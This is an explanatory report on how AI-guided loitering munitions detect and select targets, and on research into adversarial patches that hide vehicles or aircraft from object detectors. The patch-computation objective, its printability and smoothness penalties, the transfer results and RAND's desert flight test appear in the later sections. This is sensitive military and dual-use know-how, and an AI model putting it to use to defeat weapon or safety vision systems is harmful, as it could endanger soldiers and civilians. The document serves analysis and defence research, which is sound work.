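# Can Loitering Munitions Be Fooled by Visual Deception, and Can They Harm the Forces That Use Them?

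## What a loitering munition sees and how it chooses a target

A loitering munition is an armed drone that waits or searches over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. Israeli companies began developing these weapons in the 1980s to attack air-defence radars, according to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a study of 24 models. Armed forces now also use them against tanks, trucks and people.

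A growing number of loitering munitions carry a camera and a small computer running a vision model, a program that has learned from labelled pictures to find objects in an image. An opponent may be able to mislead this program with paint, printed patterns, covers or dummies, and a misled weapon may strike something its own side wanted to protect. The likelihood of either outcome depends on the steps between the camera image and the strike, and on when a person can last intervene.

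Force India's *Pin Point Accuracy* places the loitering munition between the cruise missile and the reusable armed drone. It stays near the target area for a relatively long time and carries its warhead inside its body. A cruise missile also flies itself and explodes on impact, but it normally flies to a target that its crew already knows. Bode and Watts point out that people who launch a loitering munition may know what kind of target they want without knowing when or where the strike will happen. Some models let operators call off the attack.

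Loitering munitions are harder to distinguish from first-person-view drones. A pilot steers such a drone by live video, usually towards a target someone else has already found. However, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Ukrainian companies are developing separate software for target recognition and the final approach that fits many airframes. A piloted drone with that software goes through much the same steps as a loitering munition and shares its weaknesses.

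### From the camera to the strike

If a munition is searching a road for military trucks, its camera often captures about 30 frames a second, each a grid of pixels that record brightness and colour. A distant target fills very little of that grid. At 500 metres, a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 580 metres wide. If the frame is 1,920 pixels across, a seven-metre truck is about 23 pixels long. Many systems then shrink the frame so that a small computer can process it quickly enough, which leaves the truck with even fewer pixels.

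The frame goes to the detector, the vision model that draws boxes around objects and gives each one a class, such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers train the model on many labelled images instead of writing rules for what a truck looks like, and it learns to link colours, patterns, textures and gradients to the labels, as Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told the broadcaster RFE/RL. The score reflects how closely part of the image resembles what the model learned for that class. It is not, by itself, the probability that the object is a truck. A vehicle that is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training images, may score low as a truck or high as something else.

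The software then drops every box whose score is below the confidence threshold, which people usually set beforehand, and merges boxes that overlap on the same object. This leaves a short list of positions, classes and scores. If the list holds several candidates, a person or a ranking rule picks one.

The chosen box goes to the tracker, the software that follows one object from frame to frame. Some trackers keep a small image of the object and search for the best match near its last position. Others predict the object's current position and take the detector's new box nearest to it. A tracker that matches images doesn't need to know the object's class, so it will follow a haystack just as it would a truck. The tracker outputs the object's position in the image for each frame.

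Guidance software turns that position into steering commands that keep the weapon on course for the object until impact. At this stage the system has usually stopped checking what the object is, so an earlier misidentification goes uncorrected.

The Swedish company Scaleout Systems and the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors ran most of this chain in a demonstration in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone spent about 200 seconds on reconnaissance, located potential targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds. A pilot stood by to take over, and people had set the mission's limits. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, stresses that the software relied on a map drawn by humans.

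In a separate flight, Scaleout used a detector from the YOLO family, which finds and classifies objects in a single pass over the image, making it fast enough for a cheap onboard computer. The company claimed a rate of 30 frames a second at a speed of about 20 metres a second, so the drone would have moved roughly 70 centimetres between frames. One successful mission is not enough to estimate an error rate.

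Scaleout also described a way to measure distance with a single camera, by using an object's known size. In the standard pinhole model of a camera:

range = (focal length in pixels × real height) ÷ height in the image in pixels

If the software looks up an object's real height by its class, a wrong class also makes the range estimate wrong. If the detector classifies a 1.5-metre-high car as a 3-metre-high truck, the estimated distance doubles.

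### False alarms and missed targets

A false positive is a report of a target that is not there, such as a farm truck that the detector labels as military. A false negative is a real target that the detector misses. Lowering the detector's threshold helps it find military trucks that are faint or partly hidden, but it also mislabels more farm vehicles that look a little like them. Raising the threshold reduces these false positives but makes the detector miss some of the military trucks.

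To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that 20 military trucks and 200 other vehicles are on the road, and that one detector scans them all at three settings.

| Threshold | Military trucks reported | Military trucks missed | Other vehicles reported as military | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 30 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 67% |
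| 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 91% |

The right row depends on the purpose. Thirty false alarms waste time if a person checks each report before anything happens, but they can get people killed if the weapon acts without that check.

The last column also depends on the traffic. If the same detector, at the middle setting, watches a road with only two military trucks among the 200 other vehicles, it will report one or two trucks correctly and raise about eight false alarms, so fewer than one report in five will be correct. Accuracy measured on a test range full of tanks is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a road that soldiers share with civilians.

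Developers can reduce random errors by requiring a detection to persist over several frames. This helps less when the error comes from the scene itself, since a tractor that resembles a truck in one frame will probably resemble one in the next.

Camouflage and the dazzle paint on some Russian trucks are meant to cause false negatives. Decoys, which are made to be mistaken for real targets, are meant to cause false positives. A force that lowers its detection threshold to find more camouflaged trucks also makes its weapons more likely to target decoys and civilian vehicles. Unlike moving the threshold, better training images can reduce both error rates at once.

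### Who picks the object

In the simplest arrangement, a person steers the weapon to impact. The operator can catch most errors that show up on the screen, such as the wrong vehicle, a dummy that looks crude up close, or a civilian who walks into view. This safeguard fails if the video cuts out, which can happen when jamming disrupts the link or when a hill or building blocks it as the drone descends.

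In lock-on mode, a person picks the object and the weapon follows it to impact. Viktoria Kovalchuk of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology organisation, explained in International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* that once the operator has locked on, the drone needs no connection, so jamming the control link no longer stops it.

Before lock-on, the operator can still reject a false positive. A false negative is harder to notice when the operator relies on the detector's boxes to know where to look, and harder still when one operator watches several drones. After lock-on, the operator can stop the attack if the tracker slips onto the wrong object or a bus pulls up beside the target, but only while the link works and the weapon accepts an order to abort. Bode and Watts note that the maker of the Israeli Harop advertises this ability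 to abort.

There may be little time to use it. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which draws on Russian analyses of debris, estimates that the American-made Hornet acquires targets at 300 to 500 metres, cruises at 100 to 120 kilometres an hour and dives at up to 200. These figures imply about 5 to 18 seconds between acquisition and impact.

Under autonomous target selection, the weapon picks the object to strike within an area that people have set. People can catch planning errors, such as an area that includes a bus depot or a list of target classes that is too broad, but they can catch a mistake about a particular vehicle only if they are still watching. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the news agency UNN, Irina Terekh, head of the Ukrainian arms maker Fire Point, said that her company uses both "man-in-the-loop" control, in which a person takes part in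 the critical decision, and "man-on-the-loop" control, in which the system performs certain stages while a person monitors it and can intervene. She also said that the final decision should stay with a human. Without a communications link, nobody can intervene, and any false positive that passes the threshold may become a strike.

### What the weapons in Ukraine do

Ukraine uses the Hornet mainly against Russian supply traffic. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said in September 2026 that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets at targets inside Russia in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. According to Shumlianskyi, the software identifies objects and shows their types on the operator's screen, and the operator decides which to attack. RFE/RL likewise reports a "choose-and-forget"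 attack, a form of lock-on in which a person selects an object that AI may have flagged and the drone then dives on it.

Other sources describe more autonomy. Some experts have suggested that the Hornet can identify and strike targets entirely by itself, according to RFE/RL, but a Brave1 spokesman told the broadcaster that a human always authorises the strike. According to Rozouvan, the defence publisher Janes says the weapon can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. A source close to its maker, Perennial Autonomy, told Janes (2026) that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection, but the source was speaking of the company's smaller Bumblebee drone. Ukrainian soldiers have said the Bumblebee can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview on drone autonomy.

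Part of this disagreement is about words, because a weapon can detect, follow and hit an object by itself after a person has picked it. It is unclear whether the Hornet's software could also pick the target if its users allowed it. Shumlianskyi reports cases in which a Hornet changed its target and attacked infantry, and he infers that infantry may be on its target list. But the attack would look the same from the ground if the tracker slipped from a truck to the soldiers beside it, or if the operator chose a new target.

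The first claim that Russia's V2U drone searches for and selects targets by itself came from an adversary. Ukraine's Defence Intelligence said in June 2025 that the drone does this using an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial computing module (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Operators could also fly it manually through a Ukrainian mobile network, according to United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. That same month, the Institute for the Study of War argued in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that drones of this general kind still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

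Later wreckage strengthened the case for autonomy. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that V2Us from June and July 2025 contained mobile modems, but those from October and November had no external communication system. The think tank concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. It also cites a group of V2Us that left their planned route in May 2025 and attacked a cluster of vehicles and civilians, but this is weaker evidence because drones recovered in the following weeks could still receive commands. The account of the software is also uncertain. CSIS says that the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, which normally assigns a class to every object it detects, but also that the drone recognises things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification".

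The Molniya, a cheap Russian strike drone made of foam and plywood, has at least two versions, which call for different deceptions. In the mass-produced version, the operator marks a target and the software locks on, following a moving, high-contrast shape without classifying it, according to CSIS. Paint designed to keep software from recognizing a truck would have no classifier to fool in this version, although it might still interfere with the tracker.

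An experimental version of Russia's Molniya drone carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer. Ukrainian investigators say that the one that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 picked its own aim point after operators had sent it to a petrol station. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, relaying the *New York Times*, dates the Molniya's first AI-guided test flights to May. The computer alone is weak evidence that the drone aimed itself, since it can also match terrain images for navigation. But The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drones had no antennas for remote control and that unencrypted code listed the classes of object to attack. Nvidia confirmed the hardware from photographs, while the findings about the software come from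 the Ukrainian side.

Ukraine has used this mode too, despite Brave1's assurance about human authorisation. Tom's Hardware reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said Ukraine recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. The site also reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

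Makers' claims about older weapons need the same care. ZALA Aero, which builds Russia's Lancet, says its neural networks recognise targets and guide the drone onto their weak points. A Lancet operator has described an AI aid that takes over the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one attack the company publicised told CSIS that the flight path looked more as if a human was controlling the drone.

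### Weapons without a detector

Many loitering munitions do not use automatic target recognition, so visual tricks against AI do not affect them. The Israeli Harpy picks its own target, but it does so by homing in on radar signals within preset frequency bands, so painting the radar makes no difference. Bode and Watts say an operator selects the target for its successor, the Harop, on a video feed, but Force India lists the Harop among the munitions that can search and attack autonomously. Other drones fly to coordinates. When only a person studies the video, camouflage has to fool human eyes, which is an older problem that requires different methods.

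In 2023, Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 loitering munitions they studied, the Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. Their count relied on what manufacturers and armies had made public, and it quickly became dated. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1 said that Ukrainian AI-guided drone strikes had increased tenfold during the year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. "AI-guided" can mean anything from a simple tracker to autonomous target selection, so it is unclear how many of those strikes depended on a detector that an opponent could deceive.

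## How an adversarial pattern deceives an object detector

An adversarial pattern is one computed to make a vision model err. Researchers call it an adversarial patch when it covers only part of the image, whether it is printed and placed in the scene or added digitally. Many patches look like blurred, garish prints. They don't have to resemble anything, because a detector calculates its scores from pixel values.

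The detector receives each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue. It multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, and repeats this over many layers to produce a score. During training, developers adjust the weights until the scores are correct on the training images. This does not ensure correct scores on images unlike those, so a pattern can lower a truck's score while a person still plainly sees a truck.

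A much simplified model shows how small changes add up. Suppose the raw score is a single sum of 3,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every value by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by 3,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.6. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.01. Real networks are not simple sums, but an attacker can repeat the same calculation on them in small steps.

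Researchers disagree about which visual features these patterns exploit. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites an influential earlier study that found image models rely mainly on texture, and more recent experiments that point to local shapes. On either account, the model depends heavily on small regions of the image, which a printed pattern can change.

### Computing the pattern

The attacker needs a model to work on and chooses an error for it to make. They write a formula that measures how far the model is from making that error, calculate how each pixel of the pattern affects the result, and adjust the pixels slightly to bring the model closer to the error. They repeat this process, leaving the model's weights unchanged throughout. Developers train a model in a similar way, except that they adjust the weights and leave the images unchanged.

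A pattern fitted to one photograph would probably fail when the drone arrived from another direction. Researchers therefore paste it into many images at different sizes, angles and brightness levels, and look for the pattern that does best on average. Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets From Computer Vision*, give the standard formula:

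best pattern = the p that maximises the average of log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))

Here A is the image made by transforming pattern p by t and pasting it into picture x at location l. Pr is the probability that the model then gives ŷ, the output the attacker wants. The average is over all the pictures, locations and transformations.

This requirement makes a patch much less effective. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested patches in simulated aerial images, using a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. When they fitted a patch to a single frame and let it use any colour, the model lost vehicle pixels well beyond the patch itself, amounting to 47% of the vehicle. That figure fell to 6.5% when one patch had to work for every vehicle and view, and to 3% when the patch also had to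 be printable. Success in a single photograph is therefore weak evidence that a pattern will work on a moving truck.

### The usual objective for hiding an object

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, state the usual objective for hiding an object. The attacker looks for the pattern P that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(P) = max(S) + δ · NPS(P) + γ · TV(P)

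S stands for the detector's objectness scores. Older YOLO models give each box a score for how likely it is to contain any object. The formula takes the highest score because one surviving box is enough for the detector to report the vehicle.

The non-printability score (NPS) grows when the pattern uses colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Without this penalty, the printer would substitute other colours, which might spoil the effect. When Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the results were about 46% less vivid than the colours requested.

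Total variation (TV) is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is high for fine speckle and low for smooth areas of colour, so penalising it favours larger shapes, which are more likely to survive printing and remain visible to a distant camera. The weights δ and γ determine how much deceptive strength the attacker gives up to reduce the two penalties.

Attacking newer detectors takes only a small change to the formula. YOLOv10 has no objectness score, so *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) instead lowers the detector's confidence in the class to be hidden.

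To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a detector draws three overlapping boxes on one truck while the attacker improves the pattern.

| Stage | Scores of the three boxes | Highest score | Reported at threshold 0.8 | At 0.5 | At 0.3 |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.86, 0.71, 0.40 | 0.86 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Early pattern | 0.62, 0.66, 0.38 | 0.66 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Later pattern | 0.47, 0.44, 0.35 | 0.47 | No | No | Yes |
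| Final pattern | 0.22, 0.27, 0.19 | 0.27 | No | No | No |

The detector stops reporting the truck once the truck's highest score falls below the threshold, even though the network still responds to it. It is therefore easier to hide from a weapon whose threshold is set high to avoid false alarms. In a master's thesis on hiding drones from detectors, *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, Quaranta (2025) likewise found that the attacks succeeded more often at higher thresholds.

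Real scores can fall much further. *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) shows an aerial image of parked fighter jets scored by a detector with a threshold of 0.4. With patches of random noise on them, the jets scored between 0.45 and 0.78, apart from one at 0.23. With computed patches, they scored between 0.01 and 0.04, apart from one at 0.14, and the detector reported none of them.

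### Hiding, mislabelling and false targets

The usual aim of published attacks on detectors is to hide an object, which produces a false negative. Researchers have achieved this in digital tests with people, cars and aircraft.

The attacker may instead want the detector to find the object but give it the wrong class. For example, a tank labelled as a bus could escape a munition that ignores buses. The best-known demonstrations fooled classifiers, which give one label to a whole image and do not have to locate objects. In one, a classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. In another, cited by Adhikari and colleagues, patches made a classifier label a naval vessel as civilian.

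There is also some evidence that adversarial patterns can make detectors mislabel objects. Wise and Plested describe an earlier patch, Robust-DPatch, that made detectors misclassify or miss objects even when it did not cover them. Making a detector report a tank as a bus is harder than making it miss the tank, because the pattern has to lower the tank score and raise the bus score while keeping the detector's bounding box around the object.

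A pattern could also make a detector report a target where there is none. Huang and colleagues describe a family of patches that produce such spurious detections. But a stray detection is much less useful to an army than a false tank that keeps its label from many angles and over many frames, and there is little evidence that a pattern can create one that does. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues considered using decoys to overwhelm an opponent with false positives but left testing them to future work. A physical dummy may achieve the same effect without any knowledge of the model, and it can fool people as well.

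Patterns can also help the model they are meant to deceive. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the segmentation model missed much of a plain box truck. Putting a grey square on the truck's roof improved the model's outline of it in 96% of the images. The computed pattern also improved the outline, but less than an ordinary decal did.

### What the attacker must know

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its weights, and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model, so they usually compute the pattern on a substitute and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on the real target.

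Zhang and colleagues tested how much this knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small network to classify CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and the network labelled 73% of the pictures correctly. They then attacked it using five different levels of knowledge. "Architecture" here means the arrangement of the network's layers.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
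|---|---:|
| The model itself, including its weights | 8% |
| The training images and the architecture | 10% |
| The training images only | 16% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would give about 10% accuracy, so even the attack without inside knowledge made the classifier nearly useless. When the researchers blurred the images used to train the attacker's substitute model, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%, so secrecy gave the defender very little protection in this test.

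The result is only weak evidence about a detector on a weapon, however. The attack changed pixels throughout each image after it was taken, while a patch covers only part of a scene and has to work when photographed. Any wrong label counted as a success, whereas hiding a truck from a detector means suppressing every box the detector would draw around it. The attacker's substitute model also learned to classify the same kind of tiny pictures as the target model. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case and recommend that the US Defense Department repeat the test on models it uses. They conclude, partly because of a flight test with printed patches, that hiding attacks pose less risk to the department than academic research implies.

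Patterns made for classifiers do much less damage to detectors. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested four YOLO models and Faster R-CNN, an older detector that proposes regions and then classifies them, against patches that had not been computed for detection. The patches lowered mean average precision, a summary of accuracy from 0 to 100, by only 3 to 4.4 points. YOLOv11, for example, fell from 45.7 to 41.5. Adding image noise lowered its score to 25.5, but noise can harm a detector without any patch.

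Some attacks can be developed without knowing how a model works internally, but they require access to its output. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes one that improves a patch using only the scores the model returns. The attack strongly suppressed detections by YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and substantially affected YOLOS, which is built on a transformer, a network that relates distant parts of an image to one another. Soldiers beneath a loitering munition cannot run this attack on its detector because they cannot read its scores or show it thousands of test images.

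Capturing a weapon could give an opponent access to its detection model. Ukrainian investigators found unencrypted code on the experimental Molniya. If the model's weights are also readable, the opponent can mount a white-box attack on that version. Retraining the model may not stop the attack. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) found that patches still worked well on retrained copies of the detectors they were computed for.

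### Aircraft and vehicles from above

Adhikari and colleagues' study, led by the Dutch research organisation TNO with a contribution from the Dutch defence ministry, was an early attempt to hide military equipment from detectors in aerial images. The researchers cut pictures from Google Earth and satellites into smaller images, then used 2,200 images showing aircraft to compute the patches and 850 to test them. They attacked YOLOv2 with full access to the model. Aircraft seen from above can point in any direction, so the researchers rotated the patches at random while computing them, and the resulting patterns were mostly circular.

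They compared each computed patch with a patch of random noise of the same size, because covering part of an aircraft with anything makes it harder to detect. The larger patch was a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the box around the aircraft. It reduced the detector's average precision from 100% to just over 52% with random noise and to 5.6% with the computed pattern, so about half of its effect came from covering the aircraft. The smaller patch was half as wide and half as high as the larger one. Average precision was 94% with noise and 38% with the computed pattern, which is clearer evidence that the pattern itself mattered.

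More practical designs worked less well. A large patch beside the aircraft left average precision at 83%, and a small patch with muted colours left it at 77%. The team expected a printed patch to have a similar effect to the digital one but did not test this. Wise and Plested later objected that the patches were conspicuous and that the larger ones extended beyond the aircraft, so they could not have been attached to a real one.

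Wise and Plested's own patches were less noticeable and reduced Faster R-CNN's average precision on aircraft from nearly 100% to 6.7%, compared with 69% for a plain white patch. But Wise and Plested used only five photographs and computed a separate patch for each, so they avoided the difficult task of making one pattern work across many views. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) reports a similar trade-off for vehicles. Unrestricted textures were highly effective, but textures that would be easier to apply were less effective.

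Shrestha and colleagues' patches had the strictest limits and barely affected detectors. The researchers had full access to one detector, RetinaNet. Their patch made it miss 5.3% of the vehicles it had previously found, but an ordinary decal of the same size made it miss 3.4%. Across all four detectors tested, including YOLOv8, the patch raised the miss rate by at most 2.6 percentage points more than the decal did.

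The small effect suggests that TNO's digital results depended heavily on favourable conditions, but it does not prove that detectors are safe from printable patterns. The patch also had to deceive a segmentation model and stay close to an existing decal design. The researchers computed it for views from almost directly overhead but tested it at angles of up to 70 degrees from the vertical, and the test covered only three vehicles.

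### Transfer to current detectors

Early results on whether patterns transfer between detectors were inconsistent. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* found that patterns made on YOLO worked on Faster R-CNN, but that patterns made on Faster R-CNN were not very effective against YOLO. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) tested patterns made on YOLOv2 to hide cars. The patterns failed on two detectors with very different architectures and succeeded only 10.5% to 13.8% of the time on YOLOv3, which is closely related to YOLOv2.

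The broadest comparison, *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (Bayer, Münch and colleagues, 2024), covers 280 patches and 28 detectors. The study reports substantial transfer between detectors, especially for patches made on larger models. RT-DETR, the only transformer-based family included, resisted patches made on YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 better than patches made on other models, and patches made on RT-DETR itself transferred poorly.

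Huang and colleagues found nearly the opposite for another transformer-based detector, Deformable DETR, in tests on pedestrians viewed from above. Patterns made on Deformable DETR succeeded against YOLO models about 74% of the time, while patterns made on YOLO models succeeded against Deformable DETR 16% to 62% of the time. Patterns transferred better within the YOLO family, with a success rate as high as 87% from YOLOv5 to YOLOv2. The YOLO patterns succeeded against Faster R-CNN only 4% to 30% of the time. That range is hard to reconcile with another test in the same paper, in which a pattern made on YOLOv2 succeeded against Faster R-CNN 79% of the time.

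Older patterns lose much of their effect on newer detectors. Huang and colleagues tested seven published patches, all made using YOLOv2, on the smallest versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12, which are the most likely to fit on a cheap onboard computer. With six of the patches, the detectors still found 92% to 98% of the people. With the seventh, AdvReal, they found as few as 83%. With the researchers' own pattern, also made using YOLOv2, YOLOv8 found 64%, YOLOv10 67% and YOLOv12 92%. Quaranta also found that published patches had limited effect on YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv10, and had to compute new ones with full access to the models.

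Other recent work reports better transfer:

- *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) claims strong transfer between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN in both directions.
- *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that its patches remain effective on YOLOv8, YOLO11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR2.
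- *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested patterns with restricted colour palettes on different YOLO models and measured a mean performance drop of about 0.37 compared with reference patterns.

Researchers can also compute a pattern on several models at once, so that it exploits weaknesses the models share. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches computed on two detectors had substantial effects on other detectors too. This method does not always help. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, patterns computed on several models did worse than those computed on YOLO alone. Bayer, Becker and colleagues instead trained YOLOv10 to resist their patches, computed new patches against the hardened model, and repeated the cycle. The later patches worked better against other detectors than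 the first ones did.

Some high success rates against transformers come from tests on classifiers rather than object detectors. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested transformer-based classifiers with patches designed for detectors built on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The patches succeeded between 40% and 99.97% of the time, depending on the model. But the study did not compare them with random noise, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the patterns themselves.

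In most of these experiments, the attacker also has an advantage that an army may lack, because the substitute and target models were trained on the same data. Bayer, Münch and colleagues used only detectors trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, as did Huang and colleagues. An earlier study cited by Bayer, Münch and colleagues found that attacks transfer better between models that share more of their training images. A military detector trained on unpublished pictures of armoured vehicles would have less in common with an attacker's substitute. But developers often train a public model further on their own pictures. If the makers of the V2U did this with YOLOv5, which the drone reportedly runs, an opponent could start from the same public model.

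## Whether printed patterns work from the air

A computed pattern can affect a drone only if it still works once printed and viewed in sunlight, from a distance, by a moving camera. Researchers have seldom tested this from above. *CBA* (2023), a study of patterns placed around a target, calls physical attacks on aerial detection "somewhat scarce". Two published tests are detailed enough to compare. Both teams had full access to the detectors they attacked, yet the patches failed in one test and only partly worked in the other.

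### A Jeep in the desert

RAND researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in Kern County, California, while a photographer filmed it with a drone from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). Zhang and colleagues summarise the test, and *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a technical account of what appears to be the same one. The photographer shot 22 video sequences, all but one at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Most of the footage was shot from 400 feet, but in some shots the drone swoops towards the Jeep, much as a munition would. The main patches were sheets of matte paper four feet (1.2 metres) square. The team fixed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route.

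The researchers attacked three versions of the detector Faster R-CNN. One was trained on satellite images, one on photographs taken from aircraft, and one on drone photographs of a Humvee in the Californian desert. None had a class for Jeeps, but when the vehicle carried no patches, all three drew a box around it in most frames, whatever the label.

The team first added the patches digitally to the kinds of images each detector was trained on. The table shows mean average precision, out of 100, for the larger of two patch sizes.

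| Detector's training images | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Satellite | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Aircraft | 45 | 27 | 0 |
| Drone, Humvee only | 71 | 71 | 2 |

Zhang and colleagues describe these results as detection rates of nearly zero, but the satellite detector was already inaccurate, and in the Humvee test the detector still boxed most of the vehicles. Average recall, the share of real vehicles it boxed, fell only from 77 to 73. The detector also drew false boxes on the patch, which ruined its precision. Recall counts low-confidence boxes, so a strict confidence threshold might have removed some of the correct ones too.

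The printed patches did much worse. Zhang and colleagues report that the patches distracted the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer clearly distinguish the pattern. In their example from 100 feet, the detectors detected the Jeep as two objects instead of one, so a munition looking for vehicles would still have a target.

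Hartnett and colleagues judge the result more harshly. They could not find "a single frame in which the patches worked as intended" and conclude that the patches caused neither false positives nor false negatives. The split Jeep appears to contradict that conclusion. Neither account gives a detection rate for the printed patches, so the 100-foot limit is a rough observation rather than a measured threshold.

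### Why RAND's patches failed

Scale is the main suspected cause of the failure. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents a 48-metre square. The team printed it on paper 1.2 metres wide, about 40 times smaller. In a digital check, even shrinking the patch or the image to 89.5% of its size removed the effect completely. The researchers had designed one patch to work at scales from half to double, but it did no better.

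Hartnett and colleagues also checked their method for mistakes. When they photographed the patches close up with a phone, the detector again reported false objects on them, so printing alone had not destroyed the effect. Patches added digitally to the desert footage worked too. But the detector reported no false objects in a phone photograph of the Jeep with several patches attached. The researchers suggest that differences in scale and lighting could explain this. The desert also had glare, dust clouds and trees that partly hid the Jeep.

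The type of attack was also poorly suited to hiding a vehicle. The researchers designed patches to maximize the detector's overall error, rather than to lower the scores of the boxes on the target. In digital images, such a patch attracts false boxes and sometimes prevents the detector from finding real objects elsewhere in the picture. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that attaching one to the Jeep made little practical sense as a way to hide it, because the patch would replace one detection with several. They put it there so they could film it against many backgrounds.

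They also left out most of the random changes in size, angle and brightness that normally help a pattern work in real conditions. The test is therefore stronger evidence against these particular patches than against printed patterns in general. Hartnett and colleagues accept that other attacks might work, but suspect that a patch effective across a wide range of real conditions would be very difficult, if not impossible, to make.

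### RAND's wider conclusion

Zhang and colleagues argue that hiding attacks pose less risk to the US Defense Department than academic research implies, and they rely only partly on the flight test. They also argue that the attacker needs a lot of information, cannot control the camera's angle or distance, and often has cheaper and more effective ways to hide.

They consider distant surveillance by an aircraft at 25,000 feet that may be 250 kilometres from the target. They estimate that a pattern would then have to be at least the size of a football field, which rules out putting it on a moving vehicle. A loitering munition comes much closer, so this estimate does not apply to it.

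Zhang and colleagues add that even a nearly perfect pattern would not hide a moving vehicle from video. If it worked in 99% of frames, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, which they consider enough for a clever algorithm to track it.

This estimate treats each frame as independent, as they acknowledge in a note in their report. But successive frames are not independent, because the drone moves so little between them that the angle, the light and the pattern's apparent size hardly change. If the pattern works in one frame, it will probably work in the next.

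Suppose instead that the pattern fails only when sunlight glints off it, for one second in every 100. It still works in 99% of frames, but the vehicle now goes undetected for 99 seconds at a time. If a drone watches the vehicle for ten seconds, the chance of at least one detection is about 95% if the pattern fails independently in each frame, but about 11% if all the failures fall within that one second. A munition with only a few seconds to find its target could easily miss the glint.

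Clustering can also help a drone whose software requires a detection to persist over several frames. If the frames were independent, three correct detections in a row would occur about once every nine hours, but a one-second burst provides 30 in a row, enough to start a track. The 3.3-second figure is therefore a poor estimate of how long a pattern could protect a vehicle, and the actual time could be shorter or longer. The 99% success rate is also hypothetical, and neither flight test measured anything like it.

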